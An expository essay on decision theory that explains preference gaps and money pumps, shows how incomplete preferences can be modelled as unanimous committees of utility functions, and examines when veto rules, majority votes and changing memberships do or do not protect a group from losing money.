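# Why committees and markets can resist money pumps without a utility function

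## Preferences, gaps and money pumps

Decision theory studies how an agent with given preferences and beliefs should choose, where an agent can be a person, a firm, a committee or a computer program. The usual model gives the agent a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. A well-known argument for this model is that agents are vulnerable to money pumps if and only if they lack a utility function. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences than some alternative that was available.

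Groups are an awkward case because their members may disagree so much that no single set of numbers describes what the group wants. But if a board accepts a trade only when no member objects, it is hard to see how a trader could take all its money, since members would veto any step that hurt them. Financial markets look similar. People constantly search them for free money and find little, yet most economists doubt that one utility function describes a whole market. Whether such groups are really safe, and what they give up for that safety, depends on distinctions that people blur when they talk about "not having a preference".

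### Preferences and gaps

The relation "at least as preferred as" is enough to define preference, indifference and preference gaps. If X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X, the agent prefers X. If the relation holds in both directions, the agent is indifferent. If it holds in neither direction, the agent has a preference gap between X and Y, written X || Y. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses these definitions in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), with the example of someone who cannot compare an apple and an orange.

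Preferences are complete when they have no gaps, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They are transitive when, if X ranks at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, X also ranks at least as high as Z. A utility function in the full sense, which gives two options equal numbers when the agent is indifferent between them, requires both properties, because any two different numbers have a larger one and "at least as large as" is transitive. If there are finitely many options, the two properties are also sufficient, because each option can be scored by the number of options it ranks at least as high as, and these scores form a utility function.

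A gap looks much like indifference from the outside, because in both cases the agent has no preference and might take either option. Philosophers tell them apart with the small-improvement test. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album lost years ago, and a dollar is then added to the egg. If the person had been exactly indifferent, they would now prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, just as they would prefer one of two ten-dollar piles if a dollar were added to it. Plausibly, though, they still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. If so, the original attitude was a gap.

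The same three options show why giving unranked options equal numbers doesn't save the utility function. The egg would have to score the same as the album, and the album the same as the egg with the dollar, so the extra dollar would be worth nothing, which is false. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) make this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* with two friends sharing a pizza. Together the friends have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so no assignment of numbers fits their preferences.

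The test assumes that preference carries across indifference: if an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it must prefer X to Z. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces the argument based on this test to a 1954 remark by Leonard Savage, and proves that it is valid in a given case exactly when this condition holds. One of Gustafsson's examples, which he uses for another purpose, shows how the test can fail otherwise. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and improving the one-lump cup to three lumps still doesn't make it preferable to the two-lump cup. The test would therefore indicate a gap where there is none. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (Raleigh,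 2023) concludes that the argument cannot count against completeness unless one already has an independent reason to keep transitivity instead.

As a point of logic that seems right. It matters less for a committee, meaning a set of members, each with a utility function, who decide jointly whether to leave the current state. If the committee ranks X at least as high as Y only when every member does, its ranking is transitive automatically, because each member's numbers are. And someone who only wants to know that there is a gap somewhere among the three options can assume less. For that, van Hees and colleagues show, it is enough that no chain of "at least as preferred" steps leads from X to Y when the agent strictly prefers Y to X. (The coffee drinker fails even this: one lump is as good as two, two are as good as three, and three are better than one.)

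Observing a single choice cannot replace the test, because a person who has to take either the egg or the album will take one whether they prefer it, are indifferent or have a gap in their preferences. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, points to a distinction between psychological preference, which can naturally be incomplete, and the preference that an economist infers from choices, which cannot. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that researchers who collect preference data, including data for language models, often make people choose between options they cannot compare, and so record complete preferences that those people do not have.

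Repeated trading is more informative, at least on one reading of what a gap means. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) takes "no preference" to mean that the agent keeps whatever it already has. An indifferent agent will swap two options back and forth as long as swapping is free. Wentworth's kind of agent keeps whichever of the two it holds, so the status quo (the state it is in when an offer comes) affects what it ends up with. The definition of a gap doesn't require this behavior. Another agent with the same gaps might swap on a whim, which can leave it worse off.

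### A pump with numbers

The classic victim of a money pump has cyclic preferences: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose this agent starts with A and $100, and would pay a dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts all three trades and ends up with A and $97, and the trader can begin again. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

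Intelligent people can have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. When the salaries differ by $500, the academic chooses the more prestigious post, and so prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. When they differ by $1,000, the academic chooses the higher salary, and so prefers assistant to full. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract collects $60 every time the academic goes through all three.

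This pump works only on an agent that does not look ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance. It can predict that it would take the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $97, while refusing would leave it with C and $99. It prefers C, so it refuses the second trade. It has then paid one dollar for something it prefers to A, and nobody has cheated it. A pump is evidence of a defect in the preferences only if the agent knew what was coming, because anybody can lose money to someone with better information.

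Gustafsson repairs the pump by moving the payment to the front. The agent holds A, and the trader opens by asking for a dollar to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B for A, free of charge. If it refuses that as well, the trader will offer C for A. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A. So at the second offer it would really be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer it is really choosing between A less a dollar and B, and it prefers A by more than a dollar. It pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing three times, and it knew this, but it could not trust itself to refuse. (The reasoning assumes that at each offer the agent considers only what it can still reach, an assumption that becomes important once agents are allowed to stick to plans.)

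### Two standards of safety

In the repaired pump, the agent's preferences require each losing step. Gustafsson calls such a pump forcing. In a non-forcing pump, the agent's preferences permit every step, but they would also have permitted it to decline at least one. Gaps can expose an agent to non-forcing pumps. Someone who owns the egg and the dollar may swap both for the album, since they prefer neither option, and may then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason. They have lost the dollar, though their preferences didn't require either swap. Whether gaps also expose an agent to forcing pumps is disputed.

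Much of the disagreement about committees comes from confusing two standards for an agent. The first is that it never suffers a sure loss, meaning that no series of offers takes it from what it has to something it likes less. The second is that it never misses a sure gain, meaning that it never ends with one outcome when it could have reached another that it prefers. A committee misses a sure gain when it could have reached an outcome that every member prefers to the one it ends with. An agent that refuses every offer meets the first standard but fails the second, because it misses every gain it is offered.

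Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, draws a similar but slightly different distinction. An agent is "unexploitable" if its preferences never compel it to a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. The egg owner who swapped on a whim lost a dollar but still counts as unexploitable in Petersen's sense, because no preference compelled the swaps. To be sure of never losing, then, an agent with gaps in its preferences also needs a rule for what to do when those preferences don't settle the choice.

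Unanimity is such a rule. Wentworth argued in 2019 that a committee which must agree unanimously to any change cannot be pumped, even though no utility function describes its preferences. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he made the same claim about ideal financial markets and explained it by path dependence, meaning that where such a system ends up depends on the order in which offers arrive. In 2023, writing with Lorell, he retracted part of the claim. They argued that the committee may never lose anything, but its members could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and so incomplete preferences "do imply a dominated strategy", one that is worse than another available to the committee. On this view, unanimity meets the first standard above but not the second. Petersen rejects the 2023 argument and holds that an agent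 with gaps can meet both standards if it plans ahead by the right rule.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not cover

Readers who know some utility theory may think that a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, settled all this long ago. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent can be described as maximizing expected utility, the average of its utility numbers weighted by their probabilities, if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that an agent that prefers X to Y still do so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. The fourth, continuity, requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and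 Z is better than Y and another is worse.

This theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. Completeness is one of its premises, and it does follow that a committee with gaps in its preferences is not an expected-utility maximizer, but not that anyone can take the committee's money. Showing that requires a separate argument that violating a given condition exposes the agent to a money pump, and such arguments need their own assumptions, for instance about foresight or which offers are possible. Gustafsson tries to give one for each condition. He thinks he succeeds for completeness, transitivity and independence, and comes close for continuity. But his argument for transitivity assumes that completeness has already been established, so for an agent with gaps, much depends on his argument for completeness.

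Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted this premise. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes them as finding it "very dubious" that an idealization with complete preferences is appropriate or even convenient. Lederman quotes Robert Aumann as calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume the agent can compare every pair of options. According to Lederman, the dominant approach since then has been to represent an agent with preference gaps by a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

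## How to describe incomplete preferences as a committee

We can picture a set of utility functions as a committee with one member for each function. It is easy to work out the committee's joint preferences from its members, but finding members who would produce given joint preferences takes a short procedure. The procedure always succeeds for a finite list of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycle.

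The friends who share a pizza in *Why Not Subagents?* are David and John, who rate five toppings as follows:

| Friend | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

They decide by a veto rule: they accept a trade only if it makes neither of them worse off and at least one better off, and otherwise they keep the pizza they have. (Neither rates two toppings equally, so here both have to gain.)

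John and David both rank sausage first and cheese last, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and mushroom, while John prefers either of those to anchovy, so one of them would veto any trade between anchovy and either topping. The friends therefore jointly rank eight of the ten pairs of toppings and have gaps in the other two.

Those two gaps rule out a utility function, because the friends also prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The same problem arises whenever one state has a gap with two others and the agent prefers one of those two to the other. *Why Not Subagents?* calls such preferences "strongly incomplete". It also argues that without such a triple, the states fall into tiers, with gaps or indifference only inside a tier, so numbering the tiers gives a utility function of sorts. If mushroom were off the menu, for example, the friends could score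 cheese 0, pepperoni and anchovy 1, and sausage 2. But this only works on a coarse menu. If the friends can also have the anchovy pizza plus a dollar, and John still prefers pepperoni, then pepperoni has a gap with both anchovy options, even though the friends prefer the one with the dollar.

A committee with incomplete preferences can still have a looser kind of utility function, which Wentworth's 2019 essay calls "weak". It must rank two options correctly when the agent prefers one of them, but it can rank them in any way when the agent has no preference. One example scores cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage from 0 to 4, in that order. But anyone who used those scores to predict trades would expect the friends to swap anchovy for pepperoni, which David vetoes.

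### The procedure

Suppose an observer knows only the friends' joint preferences and wants to find members who would produce them.

1. List the states, including everything the agent cares about, such as how much money it has left. Treat two states as one if the agent is exactly indifferent between them.
2. Draw an arrow from X to Y wherever the agent prefers Y to X.
3. Check for cycles by repeatedly crossing out a state that no remaining arrow points to. If every state eventually goes, there is no cycle. If some states are left and each has an arrow pointing to it, there is a cycle among them, and no committee fits.
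4. Add the arrows that transitivity implies. If there are arrows from cheese to mushroom and from mushroom to pepperoni, there must be one from cheese to pepperoni.
5. Find the fewest complete rankings that respect every arrow and that all agree about a pair of states only where there is an arrow.
6. Make each ranking a member, whose utility for a state is the number of states ranked below it.

For the pizzas, the arrows fix the order of everything except anchovy, which can go below mushroom, between mushroom and pepperoni, or above pepperoni. Each of the three resulting rankings is a completion, meaning a complete ranking that keeps every existing preference and fills every gap, so none of them alone can represent the incomplete preferences. Pairing the middle ranking with either of the others also fills a gap. The committee would unanimously prefer pepperoni to anchovy if the other ranking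 put anchovy lowest, and anchovy to mushroom if it put anchovy highest. The only pair that works is therefore the rankings with anchovy lowest and highest, which are John's and David's. Counting the states below each topping reproduces the numbers in the table.

Step 5 always has a solution when the list is finite. If no chain of arrows connects two states X and Y, adding an arrow between them in either direction cannot close a cycle, so some completion puts X above Y and another puts Y above X. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, collect two such rankings for every gap. All of these rankings respect the arrows, and at least two of them disagree at every gap, so the rankings all agree on exactly the original preferences.

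### How many members it takes

Using two rankings for every gap is usually far more than necessary. Dushnik and Miller define the dimension of a set of preferences, now usually called its order dimension, as the smallest number of rankings that reproduces it. Qi (2014), in *Partial-conjugates and Dimensionality of Posets*, describes this number in economic terms as the smallest number of individuals whose unanimous preferences could have generated the preferences an observer sees.

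Complete preferences have dimension one. Dushnik and Miller found a test for dimension two. Two members are enough exactly when we can draw a new arrow across every gap so that the new arrows, taken on their own, are transitive and contain no cycle. For the pizzas, the new arrows can run from mushroom to anchovy and from pepperoni to anchovy. Adding them to the old arrows gives David's ranking, and adding their reverses instead gives John's. A small committee can describe preferences with many gaps. For example, an agent with no preferences at all among a hundred options needs only two members, who rank the options in opposite orders.

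Some preferences need three members. Suppose a town council can build a library, a park or a pool, or any two of them. It prefers any two facilities to either one of them alone, and it has no other preferences. It therefore has a gap between the library alone and the park with the pool, so some member must prefer the library alone. If nobody did, the council would unanimously prefer the park and pool. For the same reason, some member must prefer the park alone to the library and pool, and some member the pool alone to the library and park.

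No member can do two of these jobs. A member who did would, for example, rank the library above the park and pool, and the park above the library and pool. Like everybody on the council, this member would also rank the park and pool above the park, and the library and pool above the library. The ranking would then descend from the library to the park and pool, then to the park, then to the library and pool, and then back to the library. That is a cycle, so the council needs at least three members.

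Three are enough. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, works out utilities for six options with exactly this pattern of preferences, and in terms of the council they are:

| Plan | Library member | Park member | Pool member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Park | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pool | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Library and park | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Library and pool | 5 | 2 | 4 |
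| Park and pool | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Each member has a favorite facility and ranks every plan that includes it above every plan that doesn't.

No smaller example exists. Qi cites Toshio Hiraguchi's result that, with four or more options, the dimension is at most half the number of options. A preference over five pizzas therefore never requires a third friend, and one over twenty states never requires more than ten members. Dushnik and Miller's version of the council example works for any number of facilities. Each plan builds either exactly one facility or all but one, and the committee needs one member per facility. Candeal gives an infinite version that no finite committee can represent.

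Step 6 can also fail when there are infinitely many options. Candeal's example is the points of a plane, ranked by their first coordinate with ties broken by the second. This is a single complete ranking, but no assignment of real numbers represents it.

Finding the smallest number of members can be hard. Fast algorithms can tell whether two are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the question is NP-complete for three members or any larger fixed number. This means that a proposed set of rankings is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a huge class of other hard problems. *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem* (Felsner, Mustață and Pergel, 2015) proves that the question for three members stays NP-complete even when no chain of preferences is longer than a single arrow, as in the council example. The paper also cites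 a result that rules out useful approximations, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm that never errs. Under that result, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the minimum for $n$ options, however small the positive number $\varepsilon$ is. Even that guarantee would be nearly useless, because the minimum is at most $n/2$ anyway.

This matters less in practice because a committee with surplus members makes the same decisions as the smallest one, provided every ranking respects the arrows, and the method of two rankings per gap is quick. Smaller committees can often be found too. *Realizability of Rectangular Euler Diagrams* (2024), which needs sets of four rankings to draw data as overlapping rectangles, treats finding them as a coloring problem. Each side of each gap is a job for some member. Jobs that no single ranking can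 do together get different colors, and each color becomes a member. The algorithm checks for conflicts only between pairs of jobs, so it can miss the minimum, but it reports whether it has found it. Its running time can grow exponentially, but it handled all the datasets in that paper within seconds.

### Preferences that depend on history

Step 3 sometimes finds a cycle because the states are badly defined. In Wentworth's example, a traveler prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. If each city is a single state, arrows run both ways between New York and Boston. But the two preferences are consistent, because they never apply on the same trip.

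The remedy is to split both cities by starting point, so that New York becomes two states, "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia". If only New York were split, an arrow would lead from New York (from Philadelphia) to Boston and another from Boston to New York (from Washington). Transitivity would then create a preference between the two New Yorks, which the traveler doesn't have. Splitting both cities gives four states and two arrows, one for each starting point. Two members can represent these preferences. One ranks both Washington states above both Philadelphia states, and the other puts the Philadelphia states on top.

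If the preferences still depend on something earlier, we can repeat the same step until they don't. The list of states may get long, since each added yes-or-no fact about the past can double it. Ten such facts can turn one state into 1,024.

Splitting can also hide a real defect. The agent with cyclic preferences paid three dollars to get back to where it started. If we label its states by the number of trades it has made, it never returns to an earlier state, so the arrows for its trades form no cycle even though it is three dollars poorer. The cycle reappears once someone adds the missing arrow, from having A and $97 to having A and $100. So a split is safe only if the list keeps every preference the agent has between outcomes with different histories. Without that restriction, any behavior would pass the test.

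### Describing a committee and containing one

The procedure works for any finite, acyclic preferences, so being able to describe an agent as a committee is not evidence that the agent has parts. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) distinguishes between interpreting an incomplete preference as the unanimous view of a family of complete ones and economic examples in which the decision maker really is several agents. A couple choosing a pizza is several agents, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album may be a single agent who finds the choice hard.

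The preferences also don't identify the members. A third friend who ranked anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni would change none of David and John's decisions. Two committees can have the same joint preferences and no member in common. For three options with no preferences among them, one committee could have the rankings ABC and CBA, and another BAC and CAB. The rankings also don't show how strongly a member feels, so David's score for sausage could be 400 instead of 4. Preferences over lotteries give more information about the members. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* that, given a technical condition on the prizes and the standard axioms other than completeness, a set of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions represents the preferences and is unique in a well-defined sense.

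Critics of the committee model object that an agent without inner members can also have gaps in its preferences, because it lacks information or computation. Such an agent may not act like a committee. Holding A, it might accept B plus a dollar, then trade B for A plus another dollar, and end up with A and two dollars. A committee with one member who prefers A to B and another who prefers B to A, each by more than a dollar, would veto both trades. Defenders reply that the model was meant only to describe the preferences, not the mechanism behind them.

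The reply answers the charge about inner parts, but not the problem raised by the example of the two trades. A committee stays put at a gap because of its veto rule, not its preferences, so it can match an agent's preferences and still mispredict the agent's trades. One conjecture is that evolution might find real committees more easily than imitations, because small changes to a design made of utility-maximizing parts still give a system without cycles, while small changes to most other designs don't. If so, agents that can be described as committees would be more likely to be built as committees. The mathematics of order dimension gives no evidence for or against this conjecture.

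The critics also point out that even if a committee perfectly describes every agent with gaps in their preferences, those agents don't necessarily share a committee's other properties. For instance, the members of a real committee can talk to each other and strike bargains, but someone whose gaps come from never having thought about the choice has no members who could do so.

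## Checking that a veto rule cannot be pumped

*Why Subagents?* gives no proof that a committee requiring unanimity cannot be money-pumped. A proof takes only a few lines and shows what protects the committee.

Suppose a group's state consists of an option $x$, such as a pizza, and an amount of money $m$ in a shared purse. Member $i$ gives this state the utility $u_i(x,m)$, and every member prefers more money in the purse to less. The group follows the veto rule, so no trade it accepts lowers any member's utility. Now suppose a chain of accepted trades brought the group back to $x$ with a smaller amount $m'$ in the purse. Since no trade lowered anyone's utility, $u_i(x,m') \ge u_i(x,m)$ for every member. But every member prefers more money, so $u_i(x,m') < u_i(x,m)$. These can't both be true, so no such chain exists.

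The same reasoning shows that the group can never reach a state that even one member likes less than the starting state. It applies to each member separately, so the group's money is safe as long as one member cares about it, has tastes that don't change and can block any trade, even if all the others would vote for anything.

The proof doesn't use the veto rule's requirement that at least one member gain from each trade. With this requirement, every accepted trade raises the sum of the members' utilities, so the group never returns to exactly the same state, and if there are finitely many states it eventually stops trading. Without it, members who were all indifferent could trade in a cycle, but only if they paid nothing to do so.

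Gustafsson's repaired pump also fails. In it, the agent pays up front because it cannot trust itself to refuse later offers. But any later trade a committee accepts will leave every member at least as well off as now, whereas paying the trader would leave them all a dollar poorer, so they refuse to pay.

### How much an outsider can take

The group may still pay a high price for something it wants. Suppose member $i$ values option $x$ at $v_i(x)$ dollars, so that the utility of a state is $v_i(x)$ plus the money in the purse. If the group started with option $s$ and now has $x$, having paid outsiders a total of $P$, then $v_i(x) - P \ge v_i(s)$ for every member. The total can't be more than the gain of whichever member gains least. Outsiders may be able to choose where the group ends up, so the bound is

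$$P \le \max_x \min_i \,[v_i(x) - v_i(s)],$$

where $x$ ranges over the options the group can reach.

We can treat David and John's pizza utilities as dollar amounts. If they start with cheese, the smaller of their two gains is $1 for mushroom, $2 for pepperoni, $1 for anchovy and $4 for sausage, so a trader can get at most $4 from them. At exactly $4 neither friend would gain, so the trader has to charge a cent less. If they start with mushroom, sausage is worth $3 more to David and $2 more to John, so the trader can get at most $2.

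A trader can't exceed the bound by splitting the deal into steps. If the friends pay $1 to go from cheese to mushroom and then $2 to go from mushroom to sausage, the trader collects only $3, because David's gain limits the first price and John's limits the second.

The trader can also collect only once, because neither friend would pay to swap the sausage pizza for anything else. If somebody gives them a new cheese pizza every evening, the trader can charge them almost $4 each time, but they also get a sausage pizza each time.

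If the friends have separate money, the trader can charge each of them, and the bound becomes the largest total gain, which is $8 starting from cheese and $5 starting from mushroom. The trader can also use one friend's money to buy the other's consent. Swapping mushroom for anchovy is worth $2 to David and costs John $1. The trader can charge David $1.90, give John $1.05 and keep 85 cents, and both friends are slightly better off.

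### Why a majority is not enough

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share a purse and value three options, in dollars, as follows:

| Member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Ann, Ben and Cara have A and decide by majority vote. A trader offers them C in exchange for A plus a dollar, and Ben and Cara outvote Ann. The trader then offers B for C plus a dollar, and Ann and Ben outvote Cara. Finally, the trader offers A for B plus a dollar, and Ann and Cara outvote Ben. The group has A again and $3 less. Each member won two votes, gaining $5 from each before the fee, and lost one, which cost them $10.

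This is Condorcet's paradox, and *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) uses the same three rankings to illustrate it. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, just like the agent in the classic money pump. Under the veto rule, Ann would have blocked the first trade.

Other voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a rule compares every pair from a set of three or more options, allowing ties, and bases each comparison only on how the members rank those two options. Suppose it also follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any such rule produces a cycle through all the options for some set of member rankings. The veto rule avoids these cycles because it leaves some pairs unranked, which is also why the committee has no utility function.

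Requiring more than a simple majority helps up to a point. A winning coalition is a set of members whose votes are enough to pass a trade. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) explains a 1979 theorem by Nakamura, which depends on the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member belonging to all of them. The group's preferences can't contain a cycle if there are fewer options than this number, but with this many options or more, some set of member preferences produces one.

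The safe half of the theorem is easy to see. A cycle through three options needs three winning coalitions, one for each step. Anyone who belonged to all three would have approved every step, and so would have cyclic preferences. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) gives a version of the theorem whose only assumption about members' preferences is that they have no cycles.

Ann, Ben and Cara can form three pairs, and nobody belongs to all three, so three options are enough for a cycle. If a board of ten needs nine votes, it takes ten winning coalitions, each missing a different person, to leave no member in common, so a cycle is possible with ten options but not with nine. Under unanimity the only winning coalition is the whole group, so no number of options can produce a cycle. The same is true if a single member belongs to every winning coalition.

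Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, warns that cycles are easy to construct when the options are economic allocations. Even dividing money among the members gives far more than nine options, since each division is a separate option. Suppose the ten board members have their own money, and a trader proposes to take $10 from one of them, give $1 to each of the others and keep the last dollar. Nine members vote yes. The trader then does the same to each of the others in turn. After ten rounds, each member has paid $10 and received $9, and the trader has gained $10.

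### When members own things separately

Under the veto rule, an outsider can still reduce the total a group owns. Suppose Alice has ten apples and wants only bananas, while Bob has ten bananas and wants only apples. A middleman takes all the fruit, gives Alice six bananas and Bob six apples, and keeps four of each. Alice and Bob both gain, since neither had anything they wanted before, but together they now have twelve pieces of fruit instead of twenty.

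The middleman did not pump the group, even though its total fell from ten apples and ten bananas to six of each. Alice and Bob care only about who has what, which the totals don't show. The middleman can't repeat the trade, because Alice and Bob now have only fruit they want. They did miss a gain by not swapping all their fruit directly.

*The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (Debreu, 1951) gives a way to measure how much such a middleman could take. Its coefficient expresses the "dead loss" in an economy where some people could gain without anyone else losing. It is the smallest fraction of the economy's resources that would keep everybody as well off as they are. For Alice and Bob it is zero at the start, because a middleman could take everything without making either of them worse off. If each had started with eight of the fruit they don't want and two of the fruit they do, it would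 be 0.2, because two apples and two bananas out of ten of each would be enough, and the middleman could take up to 80% of the fruit.

*An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (Allais, 1988) describes a similar measure from Allais's 1943 book. The distributable surplus is what a rearrangement of the economy would free up, and the "loss" is the most that could be freed up while leaving everyone's level of satisfaction unchanged. Alice and Bob's loss at the start is all twenty pieces of fruit. The middleman keeps eight of these, and Alice and Bob get the other twelve. The bound on what David and John can pay is the same kind of quantity, measured in dollars from their purse.

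In Allais's theory, people search for surpluses, realize them and share them, and the economy is in equilibrium when no surplus is left. Tallon and Courtault (2000), in *Allais' trading process and the dynamic evolution of a market economy*, study a trading process that maximizes the total surplus at each stage, and prove that it converges to an allocation where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, which leaves nothing for a middleman to take. So a veto protects a group from pumps, but the group can still lose surplus to an expensive middleman if it hasn't already made the trades that benefit its members.

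### When the proof fails

The proof compares each member's utility at the start and at the end. It assumes that the members and their utilities stay the same, that every member has a real veto, and that the members agree on the probabilities if the trades involve chance.

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, shows how changing tastes can lead people in a circle. In his example, a person's ranking of three options depends on which one they had last:

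| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each ranking is consistent, but a person who starts with A will swap it for B, get used to B and swap it for C, then get used to C and swap it for A. If every member's tastes change like this, they will unanimously approve all three trades and pay a fee for each. A single member with fixed tastes would stop them before they got back to A.

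People with these tastes have what von Weizsäcker calls adaptive preferences, which means that if they prefer a new option before they have it, they still prefer it once they are used to it. They therefore won't pay to switch back and forth between two options, but they could still pay to cycle through three.

A stronger condition does rule out circles, namely that every option is worth most to people who are used to it. Let $U(x;y)$ be the utility of $x to somebody who is used to $y$. If someone used to A swaps it for B, then $U(A;A) < U(B;A) \le U(B;B)$, where the first inequality holds because they prefer B and the second follows from the condition. So $U(x;x)$ rises with every swap and can replace a fixed utility in the proof. Von Weizsäcker also proves that adaptive preferences alone rule out circles when the options are baskets of goods in continuously variable amounts, given some further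 assumptions about how preferences vary.

A trader can pump a committee whose members change, even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose David and John share a pepperoni pizza and take turns deciding alone whether to trade it. On David's day, a trader charges 50 cents to swap it for an anchovy pizza, which David values at a dollar more. On John's day, the trader charges a dollar to swap it back, which is worth two dollars to John. David and John end up with the pepperoni pizza they started with and $1.50 less between them.

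Having most of the members stay on at each change doesn't solve this. Sakamoto constructs cycles for groups of any size in which at most one person is absent at a time and everyone else gains at every step. With Ann, Ben and Cara, and values in dollars, the cycle looks like this:

| State | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | absent | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | absent | 4 |
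| 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | absent |

After state 6 the group returns to state 1. At every step, the two people present both before and after gain a dollar each, so a trader can charge the purse 50 cents per step and make $3 a round. This works because Ann's position falls from 5 to 1 while she is away and can't object, and the same happens to Ben and Cara.

Sakamoto concludes that avoiding such cycles means letting one person's absence block a change that everyone else wants. A committee could do this by refusing to trade while a member is away, or by appointing a proxy who votes according to the absent member's utilities. If members leave for good, one permanent member with a veto is enough to protect the purse. (A trustee who cared only about the money would protect it too, but would block every purchase.)

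The same problem arises if members abstain when they cannot compare two options. In another of Sakamoto's examples, people cannot rank a career as a scholar against a career as an artist, although they can rank posts within each career. They might abstain on a change that takes them from a top post as a scholar to a low one as an artist, approve two promotions, and then abstain again on a change that makes them a low-ranking scholar. Each person moves to a lower rank only when abstaining, and with three such people the group can end up back where it started. The rule therefore has to count an abstention as a veto.

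A veto also gives the group little protection if it can't keep what it has by refusing. If a trader can credibly threaten to destroy the pizza, David and John may both agree to pay, leaving them with the same pizza and less money. Lies about future offers can do similar damage. *Why Not Subagents?* points out that the friends might sensibly accept a mushroom pizza they don't want if many vegetarians are offering sausage for mushroom. But if a trader lied about those offers, the friends may be stuck with the mushroom pizza. The proof covers only members who vote on the state a trade puts them in, not on what they hope to exchange it for.

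When trades involve chance, the members must agree about the odds. Otherwise, members who expect opposite results may each accept a bet with the same bookmaker, on terms that guarantee the group a loss.

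## Gains the veto rule misses, and why the order of offers matters

A trader can't money-pump David and John, but their vetoes can keep them from getting a pizza they would both prefer. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza, and a trader offers to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap because he likes anchovy less than mushroom. Without an anchovy pizza, the friends can't make the second swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza, although both of them prefer pepperoni and could have had it for free by accepting both swaps.

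John's refusal of anchovy makes sense even if he thinks ahead. If he agreed to it, David would veto the swap to pepperoni, and John would be left with the topping he likes least of the three. To get pepperoni by this route, the friends need a plan both will stick to, or a contract in which each gives up a veto.

Philosophers call this pattern the single-sweetening pump. The agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, an improved ("sweetened") version of A. It has a preference gap between A and B and another between B and A+, so its preferences allow it to refuse either swap. For the friends, mushroom is A, anchovy is B and pepperoni is A+. The word "pump" is a little misleading here, because no money leaves the group and the trader may gain nothing. The friends only miss a gain. Their joint preferences would allow them to make both swaps, but the veto rule requires them to keep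 what they have at every gap.

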